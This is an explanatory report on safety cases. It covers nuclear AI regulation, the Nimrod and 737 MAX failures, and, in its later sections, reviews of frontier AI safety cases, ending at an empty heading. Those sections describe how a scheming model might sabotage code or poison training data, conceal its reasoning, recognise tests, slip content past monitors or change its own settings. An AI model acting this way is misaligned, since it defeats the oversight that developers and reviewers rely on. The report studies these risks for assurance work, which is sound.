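*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, published jointly by ONR and its Canadian and American counterparts in 2024, sets out principles for developers. It advises them to build on existing safety engineering and to manage an AI system according to how serious its failure would be and how autonomous it is. This is sensible when the failure rate is hard to measure, since engineers can often limit the consequences of a failure even if they cannot say how likely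 it is.

ONR has also examined specific uses of AI with industry in a "regulatory sandbox", where regulators and companies discuss a realistic proposal before anyone submits a safety case. ONR and the Environment Agency piloted the sandbox on two uses in 2023, and Fingleton's review later cited it as a success. A second project, reported in April 2026, examined two more. Both of these uses relied on supervised machine learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labelled, to interpret and categorise images. The companies involved included Sellafield, Rolls-Royce Submarines and the builder of Hinkley Point C.

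For both uses in the second project, the regulators found no fundamental reason the proposed approach would be incompatible with existing regulation. They also concluded that Britain's goal-setting system suits AI, and the discussions led the companies to consider more ambitious uses than they had first proposed. These results are encouraging but fairly limited. ONR says that the report is not a formal regulatory position and that a separate team would assess any real application. According to the report, there are also few examples of AI operating in nuclear plants, especially in support of safety.

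ONR has commissioned research on what to do next. ONR's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) describes AI technologies as having a low level of maturity and predicts that progress will depend on research well beyond ONR. As of late 2026, the methods for assuring AI fit that description much better than AI itself does.

The zero-failure test shows how much evidence an image system might need. Suppose a company claims that its model for finding cracks in pipes misses fewer than 1 in 1,000. To support this claim with 99 per cent confidence, the model would have to find every one of about 4,600 cracks representative of those in the plant. Many frames of the same crack would not count as independent examples, and a well-run plant may not have 4,600 cracks to photograph. The company could make artificial cracks, but it would then have to show that the model responds to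 them much as it does to real ones.

ONR suggests that a dutyholder may need extra protective measures during commissioning and early operation, until people better understand the AI system's risks. For the crack detector, human inspectors could keep checking every image and record each crack that either they or the model missed. The company should not multiply the two miss rates to estimate how often both miss a crack, because a person and a model may both overlook a faint crack in a badly lit picture.

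## How assessments fail, and whether safety cases work

An assessor can follow the right steps on paper and still miss a fatal danger. The clearest example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that crashed after several organisations had signed off its safety case. Boeing's 737 MAX shows that detailed rules can also fail to prevent this mistake. These crashes raise the question of whether safety cases reduce accidents at all.

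### The loss of Nimrod XV230

The Nimrod was a maritime patrol aircraft based on the Comet airliner. XV230, the first to enter service, joined the Royal Air Force in October 1969. On 2 September 2006, it refuelled from a tanker aircraft over southern Afghanistan. According to *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013), the crew received a fire warning and a smoke warning almost together within 90 seconds of the end of refuelling. The aircraft lost pressure within a minute, and the pilots turned towards Kandahar. Six minutes after the first warning, a Harrier crew saw XV230 explode at about 3,000 feet. All 14 people aboard died.

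Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the accident for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and touched a pipe at about 400 degrees, in a compartment that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. Engineers had created the danger in three stages, by fitting a hot-air pipe in about 1969, extending the hot-air system in about 1979 and adding permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

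Three organisations worked on the safety case between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

The review's executive summary, reposted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, reports that when BAE handed over its work, 40 per cent of the hazards were "Open" and 30 per cent were "Unclassified". These figures overlap because a hazard could have both labels, as H73, the fire risk from the hot pipe, did.

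At the handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The project team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully. It then classified the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". QinetiQ also signed off, without reading any of BAE's reports. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its procedures, and apologised.

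Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The project team was also under pressure. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of his review, describes a target to cut the military logistics organisation's costs by 20 per cent. In 1998 an internal team warned that the Nimrod force had too few people and too little experience, but officials dismissed the warning as "crew-room level" comment.

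### What an assessor could have seen

An assessor could have found the problem without knowing much about aircraft. ONR suggests taking three or four samples in a site inspection. If 40 per cent of the hazards were open, a random sample of three had a 78 per cent chance of including at least one open hazard, and a sample of four had an 87 per cent chance. After finding one, the assessor could have asked how many others were open and why anyone was calling the safety case complete.

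The sample might not have included H73, and nobody in 2004 knew that it would be the fatal hazard. But an assessor who traced H73 back to the evidence would have found that it had not been properly assessed. A visit to the aircraft would have shown a possible source of fuel close to a very hot pipe, with no means of putting out a fire. There was also good reason to look at the hazard again in November 2004, when a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod before the safety case was finished.

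Talking to the people who flew and maintained the aircraft would also have helped. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) reports that none of those at the Nimrod's home base had helped write the safety case, and very few knew it existed. An appendix to ONR's older guide adds that the full version was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE site.

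### Warning signs in other safety cases

Haddon-Cave listed 12 shortcomings of military safety cases in general. He also endorsed seven "traps" that Tim Kelly of the University of York described in January 2008. The table groups both lists by what an assessor would notice first.

| Sign | Haddon-Cave's shortcomings | Kelly's traps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The main dangers are hard to find | Excessive length; obscure language; equal attention to minor and major hazards | The "illusion of pictures", where elaborate diagrams create too much confidence |
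| The people who run the system do not use the document | Routine outsourcing; too little input from operators; a document that nobody keeps up to date | "Shelf-ware", which nobody opens again |
| The document describes the system as it was when new | Digging through decades-old design papers; ignoring the effects of age | None directly |
| The authors seem mainly to want a finished document | Writing only to comply; cost out of proportion to the risk; audits of the process rather than the substance | The document-centric view; the "prescriptive" safety case, which has become routine |
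| Every difficulty ends in reassurance | Arguing that the system is safe instead of asking why it might not be | The "apologetic" case, which excuses known faults to avoid a redesign; the "approximation to the truth", which leaves out rough edges; nobody with the skill to challenge the author |

Kelly's example of an approximation to the truth is a diagram that claims "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and refers the reader to the hazard log, where the position is less straightforward. The remedy is to read the log, but auditors often do not check it. At the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, a former railway inspector complained that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

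Haddon-Cave still called safety cases invaluable. He wanted the armed forces to write their own, with a major role for front-line staff. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that their authors would stop assuming that the system was safe. In a statement on the *Nimrod Review* (2009), he welcomed the government's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations.

The term "safety case" is still used, but the content has changed. *MASSC*, the Ministry of Defence's manual on safety cases for military aircraft, requires an argument that the aircraft is safe to operate and another that people are operating it safely. Its questions for reviewers include how involved the users were and which risk controls are weak. The person responsible for operating the aircraft must report on the case every year. These are good responses to the Nimrod's failings, though a yearly report can become routine too.

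### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Nimrod accident alone does not show that fixed rules are safer than safety cases, because serious accidents also happen under fixed rules. Boeing certified the 737 MAX under some of the most detailed safety rules in any industry, and two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled at steep angles. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the aircraft's angle. In both crashes, a false reading set it off repeatedly, and the pilots could not keep the nose up.

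American rules already required manufacturers to make more serious failures less likely, and to ensure that no single failure could cause a catastrophe. The protection MCAS needed therefore depended on how serious Boeing judged an unwanted activation to be. Boeing rated it "major" in normal flight, two grades below "catastrophic", partly because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and respond within a few seconds. A single sensor was acceptable at that grade.

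Boeing also changed the system during development. It raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and allowed it to operate at lower speeds. In 2019 a panel of American and foreign aviation authorities reported that information about MCAS had reached the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, in fragments and through separate groups, which made the effect of the changes hard to recognise. A congressional inquiry found in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator, and had considered the result catastrophic.

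The FAA's rule was reasonable, but Boeing applied it to the wrong rating. The Nimrod team made a similar mistake when it labelled H73 "Tolerable". Under either kind of regime, an assessor should ask which assumption would change the rating if it were false, and look for evidence on that assumption. For MCAS, that assumption concerned the pilots' response time, which Boeing could measure in a simulator. The assessor should ask again whenever the system changes.

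### Fukushima and the British principles

On 11 March 2011, a tsunami about 14 metres high struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The plant's four oldest reactors stood about 10 metres above sea level, and the owner, TEPCO, had planned for a wave of about 6 metres. The flood disabled most of the emergency electricity supply, and three reactor cores melted. TEPCO had calculated in 2008 that a wave could reach 15.7 metres, but asked for further study instead of building protection.

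Mike Weightman, then Britain's chief nuclear inspector, examined the lessons for British plants. He found no significant weaknesses in the licensing system and no significant gaps in the SAPs, but he asked ONR to consider whether inspectors needed more guidance, particularly on "cliff-edge" effects, where a slightly worse event has much worse consequences. For example, a flood just below the top of a sea wall does little damage, but a slightly higher one can disable every generator behind it.

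British plants must normally withstand natural hazards of a severity expected no more than once in 10,000 years. For each kind of hazard, a plant has about a 0.4 per cent chance of meeting something worse over 40 years. The 2014 edition of the SAPs therefore gave more attention to events beyond the design limit. It included a principle on analysing them, and expanded the advice on severe accidents and on sites where one event can affect several facilities.

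ONR's older guide to safety cases lists two related mistakes. One is analysing hazards separately when they may be linked, such as an earthquake and a tsunami. The other is making an unsupported assumption early in a safety case and treating it as a fact later.

ONR was judging its own principles after Fukushima, so its favourable verdict deserves some caution. But the wording of principles was probably not the main failure in Japan, and better guidance would have achieved little without a regulator willing to enforce it. TEPCO had an estimate of a wave high enough to flood the plant and did not act on it in time. Japan's parliamentary investigation blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the company.

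### The objection that safety cases invite bias

Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who ran the 1986 experiment with John Knight on separately written programs, thinks the task itself is at fault. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson 2016, first circulated in 2011) argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will tend to interpret unclear evidence in their favour. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. Someone can nearly always produce an argument that a system is safe, even if it isn't.

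Her remedy is to give the analyst the opposite goal, which is to show how the system could be unsafe. The analyst starts from a harmful outcome, such as a fire in flight, and works back to the conditions that could produce it. On the Nimrod, this would mean looking for every place where fuel could reach something hot. Engineers then remove or control the conditions the analyst finds.

Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had "much higher accident rates". Peter Wilkinson, a consultant, replied in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that the North Sea figures do not support this.

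Another reply is that a system can be acceptably safe even when the argument for its safety has many flaws. One contributor made this point in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a 2014 discussion on an engineers' mailing list. It is true, but it does not help assessors much, because they have to decide before anyone knows how the system will perform.

Many people who work on safety cases accept the main objection, that they are prone to confirmation bias. Habli, a safety researcher at York, finds this criticism of Leveson's credible, though he rejects some of her others. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research showing that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce. The 2021 guidance from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) includes a chapter on avoiding bias through changes in culture and ways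 to set out arguments on both sides. Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid suggested a simpler change, which is to argue that "the risks are controlled" rather than that "the system is safe", and to say where more work is needed.

Assessors can combine Leveson's remedy with a safety case. When the search for dangers ends, somebody has to explain why it was thorough enough and why the remaining risk is acceptable. That explanation is a safety case, or very like one. The defeaters and counter-cases described earlier build an adversarial search for dangers into the safety-case method.

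The Nimrod case only partly supports her diagnosis. The belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway" is a good example of the bias. However, BAE's analysts had already listed the fire risk as H73. Nobody then assessed it properly, and the people who approved the work did not read about it carefully, and a search for dangers would not have fixed either failure.

### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

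The most favourable figure for safety cases comes from the North Sea after the Piper Alpha disaster. *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (Zotov, 2021) cites an estimate by Det Norske Veritas, a Norwegian risk management company, that avoided accidents saved more than twice what the safety case regime cost. The estimate compares actual losses with those expected from the industry's earlier record, and includes only insured losses, so the full saving could be larger.

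It is hard to tell how much of that saving came from safety cases. Responsibility for offshore safety moved from the Department of Energy to HSE in 1991, and other new rules required emergency valves on pipelines. Companies had also just seen a disaster on a platform much like their own, and would probably have become more careful under any rules.

Timing also makes it hard to tell whether safety cases work, because governments have generally imposed them after a major disaster, as Zotov notes. Suppose an industry averages one disaster every 20 years, and its government introduces safety cases just after one. Even if the safety cases have no effect, there is a 61 per cent chance that the next ten years will pass without a disaster, and the reform will look like a success. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate had at least halved, to one in 40 years or less, would take about 120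 years without a disaster. The calculation is the same as in the zero-failure test for software.

Researchers can count smaller accidents instead, because there are more of them. But a company can reduce falls and hand injuries without making an explosion any less likely.

Comparing countries avoids the problem of timing but introduces other differences. The American commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout reported that, between 2004 and 2009, deaths per hour worked were more than four times higher in American waters than in European ones, though many of the same companies worked in both. This is hard to reconcile with Leveson's claim about offshore oil, but it is not clear evidence for safety cases either. Norway, one of the largest European producers, sets goals for its operators but does not require a British-style safety case that the regulator must accept. Europe's lower death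 rate could come from goal-setting in general, stronger regulators, or workforces with different training and jobs.

For a 2017 NASA report, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill surveyed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners. They set out seven claimed benefits of safety cases and similar arguments, with the evidence for and against each. Most of this evidence was experience and expert opinion. None of it came from comparing accident rates in similar organisations with and without safety cases.

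Sujan and colleagues (2016) reviewed how six British industries use safety cases to see whether healthcare should adopt them. They suggested that hospitals should use safety cases mainly to set out their risks, rather than to prove to a regulator that they are safe. They also asked for more research on effectiveness and cost. Their review did not compare how many accidents safety cases prevented in each industry, so it cannot show whether safety cases save lives.

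Practitioners tend to like safety cases. For *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), Cheng and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners and experts, who found safety cases useful for communication between specialists but complained of poor tools and a shortage of experienced staff. People who choose to work with a method are likely to approve of it, so their approval is weak evidence that it prevents accidents.

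In a later study, Liberati and colleagues (2023) looked at what happens when an organisation writes its first safety case. They examined 13 safety cases written by clinical teams in the National Health Service and drew on 143 interviews. Writing the safety cases helped teams find hazards, including some that nobody had noticed. But it took scarce skills and time, and front-line staff could not fix every hazard they found. Some problems seemed to be beyond even hospital boards' control, and leaders had to choose whether to address these possible harms or problems that had already hurt patients.

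The study had no comparison group and did not measure whether fewer patients came to harm, but it does support the claim that writing a safety case can reveal dangers. As the Ministry of Defence warns in *MASSC*, those findings make people safer only if somebody acts on them.

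## Guidance now published for frontier AI safety cases

Assessors of frontier AI safety cases have nothing comparable to the SAPs and dozens of technical guides that British nuclear inspectors can consult before judging a safety case. In a 2024 online discussion of *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), one co-author cited the SAPs as a precedent and doubted that anything like them existed for advanced AI agents. Another participant agreed but was not surprised, because engineers write safety cases for a particular use of a technology, such as nuclear fission in a power station, and not for the technology in general. Narrower standards did exist, including one for self-driving vehicles.

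No regulator seems to have published guidance for assessing frontier AI safety cases by early December 2026. Assessors can consult research papers, laws written for developers, company policies and the methods of a few outside reviewers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) probably comes closest to such guidance, but its advice to external reviewers draws on the review of a single safety case.

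### What the first papers ask of a reviewer

Clymer and colleagues wrote mostly for developers. They recommend that a developer describe the whole system and its setting, list the outcomes it must not cause, justify its assumptions about the setting, and then assess the system's parts separately and together. They group the possible arguments into four kinds and illustrate them with reasons a robber would not steal a diamond.

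| Argument | Claim about the AI system | Why the diamond is safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inability | It cannot cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | The robber is an infant |
| Control | It cannot cause one under the developer's restrictions | The robber is in jail |
| Trustworthiness | It could cause one but reliably behaves as intended | The robber does not steal |
| Deference | A credible AI adviser judges it safe | The head of the security company says so |

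A reviewer can get the most practical help from their account of inability arguments. Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot help terrorists make a biological weapon. Testing this directly would be dangerous, so the developer uses a safer "proxy task", such as a set of questions about weapon development. A low score supports the claim only if several other things are true:

- A model that cannot answer the questions could not give terrorists serious help.
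- The model still fails after the developer trains it on good answers, and this training is enough to bring out any hidden ability.
- The model will not gain the ability after release, through further training or better software around it.
- The developer's testers are about as good as real attackers at finding ways to misuse the model.

The last condition is hard to show, so Clymer and colleagues suggest showing a margin of safety, for instance that the model also fails much easier versions of the task. They rate capability tests as practical and potentially strong evidence. But they expect the tests to stop working as models become more useful, because a model that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities.

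Clymer and colleagues wrote one short chapter for the institutions that judge safety cases. It recommends accepting only very low probabilities for the worst outcomes, and withdrawing approval if new evidence undermines the argument. It also recommends that independent experts write a "risk case", much like a counter-case, with at least as much expert effort as the safety case. Finally, it says regulators should publish guidelines on how they will assess safety cases, with the SAPs as a model, but it does not provide those guidelines.

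Buhl and colleagues, also writing in 2024, give the reviewer a few more specific tasks. The reviewer should check that the assumptions are reasonable, that the smaller claims imply the safety objective, and that the evidence supports those claims. The reviewer should also judge the choice of objective if the developer made it, and verify some of the evidence, perhaps by rerunning a few capability tests. ONR's inspectors would recognise all of these tasks, but Buhl and colleagues cover them in scattered sentences and do not say what result is good enough.

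Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative objective that the chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below 1 in 10 million a year. ONR's draft sets its regulatory focus level for accidents that kill 100 or more people at the same frequency. Nobody could confirm by observation that a system meets the illustrative objective, because the zero-failure calculation would require about 46 million years without such an event for 99 per cent confidence. Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to use cruder objectives, such as staying below a capability threshold. They warn decision-makers not to rely heavily on safety cases until reviewers have enough expertise, access to the models and power to demand information.

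The UK AI Security Institute has also written mainly for safety case authors. Its *Safety cases at AISI* (2024) said that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the time. The institute planned to produce "sketches", which are best guesses at the argument for a particular system. Its researchers have also worked on "templates", rough arguments that a developer can fill in, including one for an inability argument about cyber attacks. Feakins and colleagues list this template among the research on AI safety cases, and report that none of the work they cite on alignment safety cases had gone through formal peer review.

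In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues describe a simple review process for the institute. A safety case's author sends it to a red team, which either returns it with feedback or passes it to a decision-maker, who can also send it back. The paper also lists basic questions that remained open, including how to word the top claim and how to measure confidence in an argument. An assessor could still use a template to work out what a good submission contains before reading the real one, as Dallas recommends for nuclear inspectors.

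### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes close to requiring a safety case. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models. For each one, a company that signs the code must give the Commission's AI Office a report that justifies in detail why the risks are acceptable. The report must also state the safety margin and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Qualified outside evaluators must test the model, unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or the company cannot find suitable evaluators after a proper search.

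Each company sets its own risk levels, though, and the chapter mostly covers what companies should submit and has little on how officials should judge it. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, wrote an example of what companies might write, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). It takes the viewpoint of an imaginary developer and has headings on the standards for model evaluations, outside assessors and the contents of model reports.

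Signing the code is voluntary, but following it is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which is law. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*. The Commission therefore has an assessor's powers, but it does not appear to have published an equivalent of the SAPs.

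California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They usually have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. State officials can check whether a developer did what it promised, but neither law requires a developer to convince the state that a model is safe before releasing it.

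Three federal proposals would go further, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), but none was law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, giving federal officials much the same position as ONR's inspectors. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

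### What developers' own policies say

Twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The company itself generally makes the final decision. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, a model that reaches a dangerous capability level can go on general release only after a corporate governance body finds the safety case adequate. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on capabilities and safeguards and advises the company's leaders.

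Anthropic publishes risk reports, which resemble safety cases. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can request an outside review of them. The trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report when Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) commented on it in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR later reviewed two sections of the report.

Two papers provide criteria for grading the policies themselves. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines six quality tiers and suggests that graders use surveys, workshops or confidential audits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve policies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from other high-risk industries. Both sets of criteria help to judge whether a company's plan is sound, but a model can be unsafe under a sound plan if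 the company's evidence about that model is weak.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews are the best public record of how an outsider can assess one of these arguments. The fullest account is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute significantly to a catastrophe through harmful actions of their own. Its argument covered nine pathways, such as poisoning the training data of future models. It also rested on three general claims about Opus 4:

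1. It was unreliable at very complex tasks.
2. It could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks.
3. It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

METR began its official review in August 2025. It saw the unredacted text, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team and sample data from earlier alignment tests. It then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm. These included that Anthropic had not trained the model to conceal a relevant ability or penalised it for writing about deception in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Such penalties could teach a model to stop writing these thoughts down while still acting on them.

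METR followed up on five subjects:

- how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitoring
- a "deceptive AI" persona seen in early versions of the model
- how much more computing power had gone into training than for earlier models
- training pressure on the chain of thought
- whether any employee had blown the whistle

The fourth question led to what an ONR inspector would call a successful deep thin slice. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

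METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. By publication it had managed only one such interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies. It could not directly verify the estimates of computing power. METR therefore had to take much of the evidence on trust, even though its access was unusually good.

For each major claim, METR rated the reasoning and the information separately, and said whether it agreed. It reserved the worst rating, "critical", for problems severe enough to make it significantly disagree with the main conclusion, and found none. An earlier version of the review listed six significant and 17 minor issues. The published version lists three and nine, partly because Anthropic had improved its report. ONR, by contrast, does not count such improvements in its ratings. METR moved closer to ONR's practice in 2026, when it published reviews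 of both the original and updated versions of two reports and recommended the reviews of the originals.

METR and Anthropic disagreed mainly about hidden reasoning. METR thought Opus 4 might have learned to conceal bad motives, or to recognise a test, without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Good results in alignment tests would then be weaker evidence than Anthropic claimed. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, largely because of experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

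METR received answers to more than two dozen questions for a report on Claude Opus 4.6. In its March 2026 review, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found several supporting claims weak. METR would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence, but it is not available to someone deciding whether to release a model.

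METR's May 2026 review distinguishes even more clearly between a conclusion and the argument for it. Anthropic had argued in a report that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR found the report's evidence inadequate and agreed only because of other evidence, including METR's own tests. Among other problems, Anthropic relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

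Evaluators' terms of access varied widely during 2026. When METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it worked unpaid, had ten working days with the model and let Anthropic review and edit the summary. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) then announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in October, and said that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. Five days later, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published a lighter review under older terms, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had seen only the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

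METR had much greater access, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed in November that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought those models might plausibly have crossed the early warning threshold by then. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and describe some of what was missing, but outsiders cannot check much of the basis for its conclusions.

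The arguments under review have also changed, roughly as Clymer and colleagues predicted. Two of Anthropic's three general claims in 2025 were about what Opus 4 could not do. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) still opens with a claim about limited covert capabilities, but most of its other claims are about whether the models are misaligned and whether safeguards would limit the harm. Those claims are harder to test. The section also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which an assessor should not count as independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

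### How much an audit can show

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a scale for how much confidence an outside audit deserves. At AI Assurance Level 1, which they call the peak of current practice and recommend as a baseline for all frontier AI, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors use more of the company's confidential information, rely less on its statements and look more broadly at the whole organisation. At Level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

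Auditors' access should match the level. It could include the model's internals, training processes, records of the company's computing use, governance records and staff interviews. To protect secrets, a few auditors might read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. Auditors should disclose their financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving between audit and industry jobs. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. An audit's findings should lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true, which is a stricter rule than the ten-year cycle of nuclear safety reviews.

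On this scale, METR's 2025 review looks like level 1. Its November 2026 work probably meets part of level 2 because METR saw far more confidential data, but that work covered only one kind of risk, not the whole company.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, thinks the discussion of auditing is getting ahead of the science. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she points out that companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could cleanly verify, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An assurance level describes how well the auditor could check the company's evidence, so even perfect access cannot make up for a poor test. These gaps are a good reason to publish the evidence where possible, so that other researchers can help work out what counts as enough. But METR's question about training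 pressure suggests that outside review can find errors before standards are settled.

### The documents compared

| Document | Intended reader | Legal force | Acceptance criteria | Independence required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clymer and colleagues | Mostly developers, with one chapter for reviewing institutions | None | Probability of catastrophe below a threshold, such as 0.1 per cent | Recommends a risk case from outside experts |
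| Buhl and colleagues (2024) | Developers and governments | None | An objective set by the regulator or developer | Separate authors and reviewers; outside review is a long-term goal |
| AI Security Institute sketches and templates | Mostly authors | None | Left open | Describes a red team separate from the author |
| EU code, safety and security chapter | Companies, which report to the AI Office | Voluntary, but one way to comply with binding law | The company's own risk levels and a detailed justification | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |
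| California and New York laws | Large developers | Binding, from 2027 in New York | The developer's own published framework | No outside approval before release |
| Developers' frameworks | Company staff and leaders | Mostly voluntary, but California requires large developers to follow theirs | The company's own thresholds | Mostly internal review |
| METR's 2025 review | Anthropic and the public | None | Whether a problem would change the main conclusion | An outside nonprofit, subject to Anthropic's publication review |
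| Brundage and colleagues | Auditors, companies and policymakers | None | The company's claims and policies, regulations and best practice | Disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods and standard terms |

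## A worked review of a frontier AI safety case

METR could question Anthropic and see unpublished material, but other outsiders often have only what the developer publishes. Six people worked mostly under that constraint when they reviewed a Google DeepMind safety case about scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with the developer's intentions. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026) describes each step of their review in enough detail for another team to repeat it.

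### DeepMind's argument

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the safety case in May 2025, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. It concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model released that year, and its use inside the company. Phuong and colleagues considered three ways a scheming model might do severe harm: sabotaging code, sabotaging research and sabotaging decisions. They argued that it would need two abilities to succeed:

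- **Stealth** is the ability to get around oversight. The model would have to match the most skilled humans, because ordinary supervision has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company.
- **Situational awareness** is the ability to work out and use relevant details of its own deployment. A basic level would be enough.

If severe harm requires both abilities, a model that lacks either one cannot cause it. DeepMind tested for both and concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one. This is an inability argument, so DeepMind did not have to show that the model was aligned.

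### The tests and scores

In the stealth tests, the model has to achieve a devious goal without raising suspicion. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes one in which the model works in customer support and can resolve more tickets by breaking the rules. A separate system occasionally checks its work and penalises violations, so the model has to work out when cheating is worthwhile. In other stealth tests, the model has to cover its tracks, get prohibited content past a monitor, or influence a person's decision without being noticed.

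A typical situational awareness test limits how much text the model can write at a time, then gives it a task that needs a longer answer. The model can succeed only by detecting the limit and changing its own settings.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than people on the stealth tests and failed the situational awareness tests. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 3 of the 11 situational awareness tests and 1 of 4 stealth tests (the original set had five), and Google DeepMind described its performance as broadly similar to that of the 2.5 models. DeepMind cautioned that the comparison with people should be "taken with a pinch of salt" and that some of its thresholds were "somewhat arbitrary".

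### How the reviewers worked

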